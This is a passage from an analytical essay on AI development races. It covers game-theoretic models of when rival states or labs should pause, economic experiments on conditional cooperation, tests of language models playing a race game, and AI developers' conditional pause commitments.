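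- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of winning safely. If C is 5, catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about whether and by whom superintelligence can be built. It makes the result of a race harder to predict.

A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does win there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone. The authors base that figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. It is therefore a judgment informed by other people's judgments. Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four worlds:

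| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe |

The paper's appendix gives enough detail to work out a threshold of doubt. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). If C is 5, the formulas make a 0.500, b −0.431, c 0.082 and d −0.325. The possible gain from pausing is 0.418 and the possible loss is 0.106, so a state should pause if it sees at least a 20 per cent chance that its rival will. The same calculation for other values of C gives:

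| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | No confidence is enough |
| 2 | 79 per cent |
| 3 | 48 per cent |
| 5 | 20 per cent |
| 10 | None needed |

Preemption gives way to Trust when C reaches about 1.6, and Trust gives way to Safe Harmony at about 8.9. Given the other assumptions, Safe Harmony therefore applies to anyone who thinks human extinction would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good.

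A smaller prize, W, makes pausing easier. If W falls to 0.7, the two boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning less.

A clear lead gives the two states different incentives. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. When C is 2, the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race, whatever the other does. This situation is called Subversion. When C is 5, the leader still prefers to pause regardless, but the laggard now prefers to pause if the leader does. The leader can therefore bring about a joint pause by pausing first.

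These results depend heavily on how Roussel and colleagues define a pause. In their model, a state that pauses can still win, and in the example with equal states it has an 18 per cent chance of beating a rival that races. This kind of pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a stop. If a state that pauses alone has no chance of winning, but the value of a joint pause stays the same, the confidence it needs that its rival will pause rises from 20 to 52 per cent when C is 5.

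The authors think governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government's estimate is high enough for it to pause. Other researchers think states are already in something like the Trust world. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions behind a race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a rival may go to war to prevent it, and hurrying makes it more likely that nobody will control the superintelligence.

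Some differences between companies and states make pausing easier for companies, and others make it harder. A company that comes second loses customers and perhaps its independence, though it can often go on selling a good product, so W is lower and pausing is easier. But a company can lose no more money than it has, and Askell and colleagues point out that this cap may lead companies to give too little weight to catastrophic failures, which amounts to a low C. The three leading developers are also near parity, where Preemption is most common, and Roussel and colleagues expect that having more than two competitors would leave less room for a pause. A government can lower c by fining a company that races while others pause, but no one can reliably do that to a great power. The boundaries of 1.6 and 8.9 therefore can't be carried over to companies.

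### When a worse disaster deters nobody

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a worse catastrophe makes pausing more attractive. Tan (2026; first circulated December 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He models the end of a race between two states, when either could deploy a very powerful AI at any time and the first to do so takes the whole prize.

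Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the harm a disaster would do to each state. The state that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The state that follows expects −(1 − π)D, since it wins nothing and faces the same risk of disaster. The disaster term cancels when a state compares the two, so deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D may be.

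Suppose the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each state 100, deployment costs 8 and the prize is worth 20. The state that deploys first expects to lose 12, but the state that follows expects to lose 20, so each would rather deploy first even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the suicide region. With these numbers it runs from 10, above which deploying first is better than following, to 35, above which the first state to deploy expects to gain. If the disaster would cost 200 instead, the lower limit stays at 10 and the upper limit rises to 60, so the states are just as eager to deploy first but expect to lose by it over a wider range of prizes.

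A state that believes it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger incentive to deploy. If it thinks its own AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, following costs it 30 on average, so it would deploy even a worthless AI at an expected loss of 28. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium, and it grows with D. The states that fear disaster most and trust their rivals least therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. This formalises the argument that "someone less careful will do it". The premium can also be negative. If the same state thought its rival's AI was 90 per cent likely to be safe, it would not deploy its own for a prize worth less than 22.5.

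Tan's result depends on comparing only two outcomes, one in which a state deploys and one in which it lets its rival deploy, which leaves out the possibility that neither will. He explains that in his model the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. This is equivalent to setting p to zero in the threshold formula.

The conclusion changes once the model includes the outcome in which neither state deploys. Suppose that outcome has a value of 0, the other numbers stay the same, and if both states rush, each is equally likely to be first and only the first pays for deployment. Then a is 0, b is −20, c is −12 and d is −16. Holding back could gain a state 12 or lose it 4, so each state should hold back if it sees at least a 25 per cent chance that the other will. If a disaster is valued at −200 instead of −100, the required chance falls to 11 per cent. The size of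 the disaster is irrelevant only to a state that is certain its rival will go ahead with an equally dangerous AI.

For the same reason, a voluntary pause agreement could work by raising p, which weakens Tan's argument that such agreements would fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. His preferred remedies would help even when p is zero. One is to make a state forfeit a large deposit if it deploys an uncertified AI. Another is to promise the loser part of the prize. In the example above, a share of about 42 per cent would eliminate the suicide region.

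### How much trust companies need

The probability p that a rival will pause depends partly on what the rival believes about the developer, although the discussion so far has treated p as fixed. Suppose each of two companies thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other is willing to pause if it expects the same in return, and each has a threshold of 1/2. If both expect willing companies to pause, p is 0.7 and they pause, but if both expect willing companies to race, p is 0 and they race. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. If the chance that a rival is willing were only 40 per cent, p could not exceed 0.4, so both would race.

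*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies. Each new advance raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and each company can stop for good at any time. If each instantly sees when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will stop too, because the rival has less to gain from racing on alone.

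The economists then let each company suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. They find three zones of trust in a version of the model where each company would stop at once if the other did:

- When trust is low, the companies race until disaster strikes.
- At intermediate levels, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable.
- When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

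In the middle zone, a company can have enough trust to stop and still have good reason to race if it expects its rival to race. Detecting a rival's stop sooner doesn't always help, because a company then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. The temptation to wait can make an otherwise stable early stop unstable, though even faster detection makes it stable again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same authors, models companies that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of that research. When the danger is low compared with the profits from growth, only racing is stable. When the danger is high, the companies can pace themselves, and constant racing is no longer stable. In between, both patterns can persist.

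In one of the paper's examples from the middle range, a company with a small lead considers slowing to a safe speed until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader will resume racing too. In that case, slowing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing throughout is worth 0.3448. A leader that is sure its rival will race therefore races as well, even though slowing is worth only 1.5 per cent less.

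But this restraint is provisional, and the leader loses little by trying it, so even a small chance that the rival will follow can justify it. By the paper's formulas, slowing is worth about 0.370 if the rival also slows down once it has caught up, and the leader should slow if it sees at least a 17 per cent chance of that happening. The numbers are illustrative, so 17 per cent is not an estimate for any real company. A developer that says it would lose too much by slowing down should still be able to say roughly how much it would lose by slowing briefly and then resuming.

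### Warnings that rivals don't believe

A developer might try to persuade its rivals to pause by showing them evidence of danger. If they accept it, they will see less value in racing. But they have reason to doubt it, because they know the developer would also gain if a false alarm slowed them down.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much suspicion of a developer's motives can weaken its warning. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the next generation of models is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that an honest developer would warn in 90 per cent of the cases where the danger is real and in 10 per cent of the cases where it isn't. On hearing the warning, the rival should raise its estimate to 50 per cent. But if it suspects that the developer would warn in half of the safe cases to gain an advantage, it should raise its estimate only to about 17 per cent.

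*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The labs can fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that something stays in its old state after conditions have changed. In the trap, labs that fear losing their place in the race wait for too high a level of risk before acting, so even compelling warnings do not lead them to act together.

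In the model, a developer can also damage its credibility by disclosing only the evidence that makes a danger look worse, because its rivals learn to discount whatever it shares. Rivals find a warning most credible when they are nearly able to verify the evidence themselves. A developer that wants to be believed would therefore do well to share tests that its rivals can repeat on their own models, including tests that found nothing alarming. Rivals may be unable to repeat the tests when the warning matters most, since the leading developer may be the only one with a model capable enough to show the danger.

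### Counting everyone's losses

A developer can have enough doubt to make pausing against its own interest and still have a duty to pause. Whether the doubt excuses it depends on whether its evidence makes the doubt reasonable, and also on whose losses are counted in a, b, c and d.

Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both pause or both race. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. Each developer that races adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. The table shows how one developer's values change with the size of the loss it takes into account.

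| Loss from a disaster | a | b | c | d | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (its own loss) | 10 | 3 | 13 | 8 | Race, whatever p is |
| 100 (part of the public's loss) | 10 | −1 | 9 | 0 | Pause if p is at least 1/2 |
| 200 (everyone's loss) | 10 | −6 | 4 | −10 | Pause, whatever p is |

The facts are the same in each row. A developer that counts only its own losses is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that counts everyone's losses should pause even if it is certain that its rival won't. Its concern for the public gives it no new evidence about the rival, so p, the probability that the rival pauses, doesn't change. But if the rival is known to count everyone's losses too, each can predict that the other will pause, and p rises towards 1.

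An impartial developer would also count its rival's profits, because customers won from a rival are no gain to the world. Together the two developers earn 20 when they act alike and 18 when only one pauses. The answer then depends on how the danger arises. So far each developer has added its own risk. Suppose instead that the risk is 10 per cent whether one developer races or both do, because somebody will reach the dangerous level anyway. With a loss of 200, a is 20, b and c are −2, and d is 0. Pausing alone now does no good, but the threshold is only about 8 per cent because a joint pause would prevent such large losses.

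The threshold is higher if the rival is more careless. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent if only the careful developer races, 10 per cent if both race and 15 per cent if only the careless one does. For the careful developer, a is 20, b is −12, c is 8 and d is 0, so the threshold is again 1/2. A developer that counts everyone's losses can therefore still have a good reason to race, but only if it is right about its rival. It should also count what people would lose by waiting longer for new medicines and other benefits, which would raise the threshold further.

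*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much it would help if three competing labs took more of the losses into account. The race runs from when AI automates programming to when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It wants the commercial prize for leading, and it considers only a third of the danger it creates because the other two labs bear the rest.

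| What the labs do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75 per cent |
| One restrains itself and the others respond | 57 per cent |
| All compete, but each counts the full danger it adds | 33 per cent |
| All follow a common rule | 6 per cent |

Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calls the calculation illustrative. With a starting figure of 25 per cent instead, a common rule brings the risk down to about 4 per cent. The comparison between the rows is more informative than the figures. If the labs count the full danger, the risk falls by more than half, but competition for the prize keeps it far above the level under a common rule. Even in the last two rows, the labs count only losses to one another, because Gan leaves harm to the public out of their calculations. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes the same simplification and notes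 that companies would find it easier to slow down together if they counted some of the public's losses.

One lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. This is partly because its rivals slow down too, cutting the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. Even if no rival ever agrees to pause, the reduction is an enormous benefit to a company that counts everyone's losses, though one interested only in winning may not think it worth giving up the lead. But Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize compares with what a lab keeps if it loses. When the prize is relatively small, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

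## Experiments on conditional cooperation and on AI races

Formal models can show how sure a developer must be of its rivals' cooperation for pausing to be worthwhile, but they assume that developers will act on the result. Economists have tested how people behave in similar games played for real money.

### Giving if others give

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 Zurich undergraduates into groups of four and gave each 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But each member lost 0.6 tokens for every token they gave, whatever the others did, so in money terms the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

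The students first chose a single contribution. They then filled in a table saying what they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll picked one student in each group whose contribution would be set by the table, while the other three gave the single amount they had chosen. Their answers could therefore affect their real earnings, which averaged about $21. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

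Half of the 44 subjects (22) offered more when the others gave more. Another 13 entered zero in every row. Six showed what economists call a hump-shaped pattern, roughly matching the others up to 10 tokens and then giving less and less. The 22 conditional cooperators were willing to give up a sure gain as long as others did the same, so their preferences turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. Developers who say they would pause if their rivals did are claiming to have such preferences.

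Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and colleagues think this helps explain why contributions usually fall when people play repeatedly. If everyone gives 80 per cent of what the others gave last time, an average of 10 tokens shrinks to about 3 after five rounds, even without free riders. If developers each slowed down a little less than their rivals had before, they would gradually return to full speed in the same way.

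Later studies found broadly similar behaviour. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications covering more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave generously regardless of what others did. The shares vary between studies. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* reports 43.6 per cent conditional cooperators and 24.8 per cent free riders. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports that 48.4 per cent of players in 134 Honduran villages were conditional cooperators and only 8.5 per cent were free riders, while 40 per cent fitted none of the usual types.

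Some of this apparent cooperation may be confusion. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 74 per cent of participants wrongly answered a question about the game after passing a quiz on its rules. Participants also gave more when computer players gave more, although computers have no use for money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated what 616 Swiss participants learned about other people's choices from what they learned about their own earnings. They concluded that *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. If they are right, contributions fall mainly because people learn that giving loses them money, which a company would know from the start.

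*Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022) reports five experiments with 2,584 people on two versions of a game with the same incentives. There were fewer conditional cooperators and more free riders when the group had to maintain an existing good than when it had to create one. A pause is closer to maintenance, since developers would be refraining from using up safety that the public already has. The 50 per cent share of conditional cooperators found in Zurich may therefore be too high for a pause.

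### A disaster that everyone shares

In a public goods game, each contribution does a little good, but restraint may prevent a disaster only when there is enough of it. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, studied such a threshold with 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability that the experimenters had announced beforehand.

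Each student's equal share of the target was €20. The middle columns below show what a student could expect to keep if everyone gave that much or if nobody gave anything.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | All give €20 | Nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

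Groups in the bottom row had good reason to miss the target, because reaching it meant giving up more than they could expect to lose by missing it. The failures in the top row are harder to explain. Everyone stood to gain a great deal from success, and the groups that failed missed the target only narrowly, so they contributed most of what was needed and still ran the risk.

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people, unlike those students, don't know the target. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had a fund of €20 and could also buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students could propose a target and make non-binding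 pledges to contribute.

Nearly all groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold was 150. They also did well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose a group knows that it needs 150 chips and has 149. The last chip costs its buyer €1 and saves her €15. If the group instead knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range cuts the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary return, so she loses €0.80 by buying a chip that is worth €2 to the ten members together. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the disaster is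 just as bad.

AI developers are in the second situation. Nobody knows what level of capability would be too dangerous, so no developer can tell whether its own restraint would make the difference between safety and disaster. A developer that delays a training run by a month bears the whole disadvantage of the delay, in return for a small and unknown reduction in a risk that everyone shares. Agreeing that a disaster would be terrible does not solve this, because the students' difficulty came from not knowing where the danger began. This uncertainty may also help explain how company heads can sincerely endorse a slower pace and then fail to slow down.

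Better knowledge of the threshold is one of two things that could restore the incentive. With these payoffs, a chip in the uncertain range pays for itself once that range is narrower than about 16 chips. In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changed sharply once uncertainty fell below a dividing line, and groups below that line often avoided disaster. Research into which capabilities are dangerous could therefore make a pause easier to agree on as well as better targeted.

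A larger loss could also have given the students a reason to cooperate. If they had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, each chip would have been worth €1.55 to its buyer, even with the wide range of possible thresholds. Similarly, a developer that gives enough weight to catastrophe would have reason to hold back even without knowing where the threshold lies.

### Binding offers

Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed despite their pledges, but people could break those pledges without penalty. Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler (2018) tested binding commitments in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings*. Each person commits to contribute if the number of contributors, counting herself, reaches a minimum she chooses. The mechanism then selects a group of contributors whose conditions are all met. In the laboratory, people contributed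 more under this arrangement than when they chose what to give without it.

AI developers could use it as follows. Lab A tells a referee that it will pause if at least two labs do, counting itself. Labs B and C each say they will pause if at least three do, counting themselves. The referee finds the largest group whose conditions are all met, which here is all three labs, and they pause on the same day. They don't need Goodin's nested promise, because the referee works out which conditions can be met together. No lab risks pausing alone, because its offer takes effect only if enough others join.

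A binding offer to pause only if a rival does can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose labs A and B would each most like to race while the other pauses. If B makes this offer, A can no longer race while B pauses. It has to choose between a joint pause and a joint race, and it prefers the pause. With a third lab, C, the offer may fail because C may hold out in the hope that A and B will pause without it. A and B can prevent this by agreeing to pause only if all three do, but C can then block the pause by refusing.

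Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) compared ways of negotiating such commitments in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*. Their participants differed in what cooperation cost them and how much they gained from it. Negotiating one commitment for everybody produced more cooperation than letting each person make a separate commitment or negotiating a joint package tailored to everyone's circumstances. This held whether or not the experimenters enforced the agreements, though enforcement helped the common commitment most. For developers, this favours a simple shared rule, such as the same waiting period for everyone, even if it suits some better than others.

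These experiments give good reason to think that binding conditional offers can overcome deadlock among people who want to cooperate but fear being exploited. However, the experimenter controlled the money and could carry out every commitment, an advantage that AI developers lack.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tests a related idea, letting rivals read each other's decision rules. A player decides whether to share a sum or take it all, and may base the decision on the other player's written strategy. The players were documents interpreted by a language model. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. For both always sharing and always taking, there was a conditional rule that did at least as well in every pairing and better in some. A simulated tournament is weak evidence of how people would behave, but the result supports the advice that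 a developer should publish its conditions for pausing.

### A race for a two-pound prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play rival companies in a technology race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paid a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, giving an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

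Only the winner faced the danger, or both players if they tied. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the version of the game. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that risk.

From these rules, we can calculate how sure a player needed to be that a rival would play safe. The table shows the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

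| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe alone | Unsafe alone | Both Unsafe | Confidence needed to choose Safe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | No confidence is enough | 64 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 68 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 3 per cent | 56 per cent |

When the risk was 10 per cent, racing made sense even for the pair as a whole. The versions with risks of 60 and 90 per cent were both assurance games on these figures, but a player needed a good deal of trust to choose safety at 60 per cent and almost none at 90. People behaved the same way in both, although Fernández Domingos and Han, who had planned this comparison in advance, expected more safety at the higher risk. They added the 10 per cent version later, with a rather different mix of nationalities. Behaviour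 in that version no longer differed clearly from behaviour in the other two once they accounted for players' backgrounds and for the influence of paired players on each other.

One explanation is that players did not have to choose Unsafe in every round to win. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a single Unsafe choice against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with a 10 per cent risk of losing it. That was worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Real developers face a similar temptation to skip one safety precaution at a time.

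The rival's previous move predicted players' choices much better than the risk did. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, barely predicted their choices. Players seem to have been responding to each other, as conditional cooperators do. However, the researchers warn that these patterns come from an exploratory analysis and do not prove that one player's move caused the other's.

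The experiment provides weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind causes carelessness, than for the claim that carelessness spreads between rivals. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis included players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

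### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave seven language models the same two-player game, with the same payoffs, number of rounds and three levels of risk. They compared 60 records of play from each model with those of the 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 per cent |
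| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 per cent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 per cent |
| People | 56 per cent |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 per cent |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but similar averages can come from different patterns of play. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both of which began with mutual safety. That model followed the payoffs far more closely than people did, choosing Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent.

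The models were also much easier to steer than people. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker rather than as very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. Simulated races between language models may therefore reveal more about the wording of the prompt than about competition.

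It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail on an eighth, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly in 97 per cent of cases, but updated the state of the race correctly in only 22 per cent and worked out expected payoffs in 17 per cent. The stronger models may well do better, but their sensible-looking moves don't prove that they understood the game.

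Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on 1,535 invented high-stakes scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. On average the models chose what was best for everyone 47 per cent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas and 57 per cent in assurance games ("stag hunts" in the paper). The gap is in the expected direction but small, and some models reversed it. Claude 4.5 Opus held back in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas but only 70 per cent of the assurance games, where holding back needs no sacrifice if the other side does the same. Changes to the game improved results by up to 31 per cent, and adding a mediator worked best.

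### From volunteers to companies

A student who gives away six tokens in these experiments is spending her own money, whereas a chief executive who pauses is spending investors' money and has to justify it to a board. The executive's private sense of fairness may therefore have little effect on the decision. A company also has staff to calculate what restraint will cost, so it is less likely than a student to cooperate by mistake.

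Other differences make cooperation easier for developers. The Zurich students were anonymous, and Fischbacher and colleagues expected free riding to be widespread among anonymous people. Frontier developers know each other, can talk, and will compete again on the next round of models. Their customers and employees can see what they do. Higher stakes could make cooperation easier or harder, since a developer has far more than £2 to gain from winning and far more than €15 to lose from a disaster.

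The findings that depend on people's preferences are therefore the least safe to apply to companies. Half of the Zurich students were conditional cooperators, but it doesn't follow that half of all developers are. Even if developers resembled those students, a random group of three would include at least one outright free rider about two-thirds of the time. In a large group, the other members might make up for a free rider, but at the frontier one company can be enough to prevent a pause.

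Barrett and Dannenberg's result applies better to companies because it follows from the payoffs. People who cared only about money would have stopped contributing when the threshold became uncertain, and companies probably resemble such people more than students do. Similarly, binding offers work by removing the risk of pausing alone, which should matter at least as much to a company's board as to a student.

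The AI race experiment has a different weakness as evidence about a pause. Only the winner faced the danger, so a player who chose Unsafe threatened the other player's earnings only by overtaking them. Players also had no way to agree to slow down. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to later versions of the game. Adding a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings, whoever causes it, would bring the game much closer to the choice that developers face.

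## What developers have promised to do if others do the same

In the experiments on binding offers, people named the exact number of contributors they required, so a referee could work out who had to pay. AI developers have been much vaguer. Whether their promises could produce a joint pause depends on who must act first, which rivals count, what proof each developer wants, what it would stop doing, and whether its promise is binding.

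### Giving way to a rival

The oldest promise, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, was to help a rival rather than to pause together. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The company left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

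This promise doesn't require OpenAI to check that anyone else has stopped, because the rival carries on and OpenAI gives way. If every developer kept such a promise, the race would end with all of them helping the leader, which would relieve the pressure to cut corners but give one project enormous power. Its weakness is that OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was value-aligned, and a company can nearly always find something wrong with a competitor's values.

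In April, Altman (2026) published a new list of commitments in *Our principles* and left the clause out. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman also promised in *Our principles* to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain what had happened to this one. OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June, so it is unclear whether the clause still applies.

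In the new principles, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is closer to a mutual pause, but it is only a prediction, and he names no event that would start such a period.

### Rules that a rival's conduct can loosen

Anthropic made a simpler promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It would pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them. What other developers or actors did could change this only in an emergency, if their recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe and more capable AI could help prevent it.

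Early in 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and no longer pledges to pause when it lacks a significant lead. Futurism's *Anthropic Scared, Calls for Global Freeze on AI Advances* describes the old pledge as arguably the company's whole reason for existing. The pledge still applies when Anthropic has a significant lead, but OpenAI's best model is close behind its own, so Anthropic could now say that it has no such lead. Anthropic thus gave up the rule for close races, where it was most useful. A company that is far ahead can stop more easily and has less need of a rule to make it do so.

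The usual defence is that stopping alone achieves little if others carry on. But Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the pledge, and Hobbes thought that a fear that did not stop someone from making a promise could not release them from it later. Anthropic might answer that Hobbes was writing about agreements between two parties, whereas the pledge was a company policy it had always been free to revise. That is a fair answer, but it means that outsiders should not have relied heavily on the pledge.

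OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made some of their safety rules depend on what other developers do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

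Clauses like these reverse a conditional promise to pause. They may let a company drop a precaution when a rival is careless, but they don't oblige it to do more when a rival shows restraint. If every company had a clause like Google DeepMind's, one careless developer could lead the others to relax their rules in turn. OpenAI's version is safer because two companies that must each stay stricter than the other can't keep relaxing their rules in response to each other.

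### The first half of 2026

In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every other company and country paused as well. Taken literally, that condition includes start-ups years behind the frontier and countries with no frontier developer. Hassabis was also only giving his opinion, and did not commit Google, which owns DeepMind, to anything.

Protesters sought a firmer promise in March, when they asked the companies to commit to a mutual pause. Anthropic came nearest to making that commitment on 4 June, in *When AI builds itself*. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued there that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They wrote that if developers could check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers "at or near the frontier also did so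 in a verifiable manner".

That wording gives Anthropic considerable leeway. "We expect" is a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone breaking their word. "Slow down or temporarily pause" would allow Anthropic to slow down while its rivals stopped. The means of checking don't exist yet, and they would have to show both that developers around the world had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead. Favaro and Clark added that someone must settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Until then, nobody can say when Anthropic would have to act on its promise.

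They also explained why Anthropic would not pause first. It could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would mostly change who was in front, without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. But they promised that the Anthropic Institute, the company's arm for research on AI's effects on society, would study how to verify a pause and bring other developers and policymakers together to discuss it.

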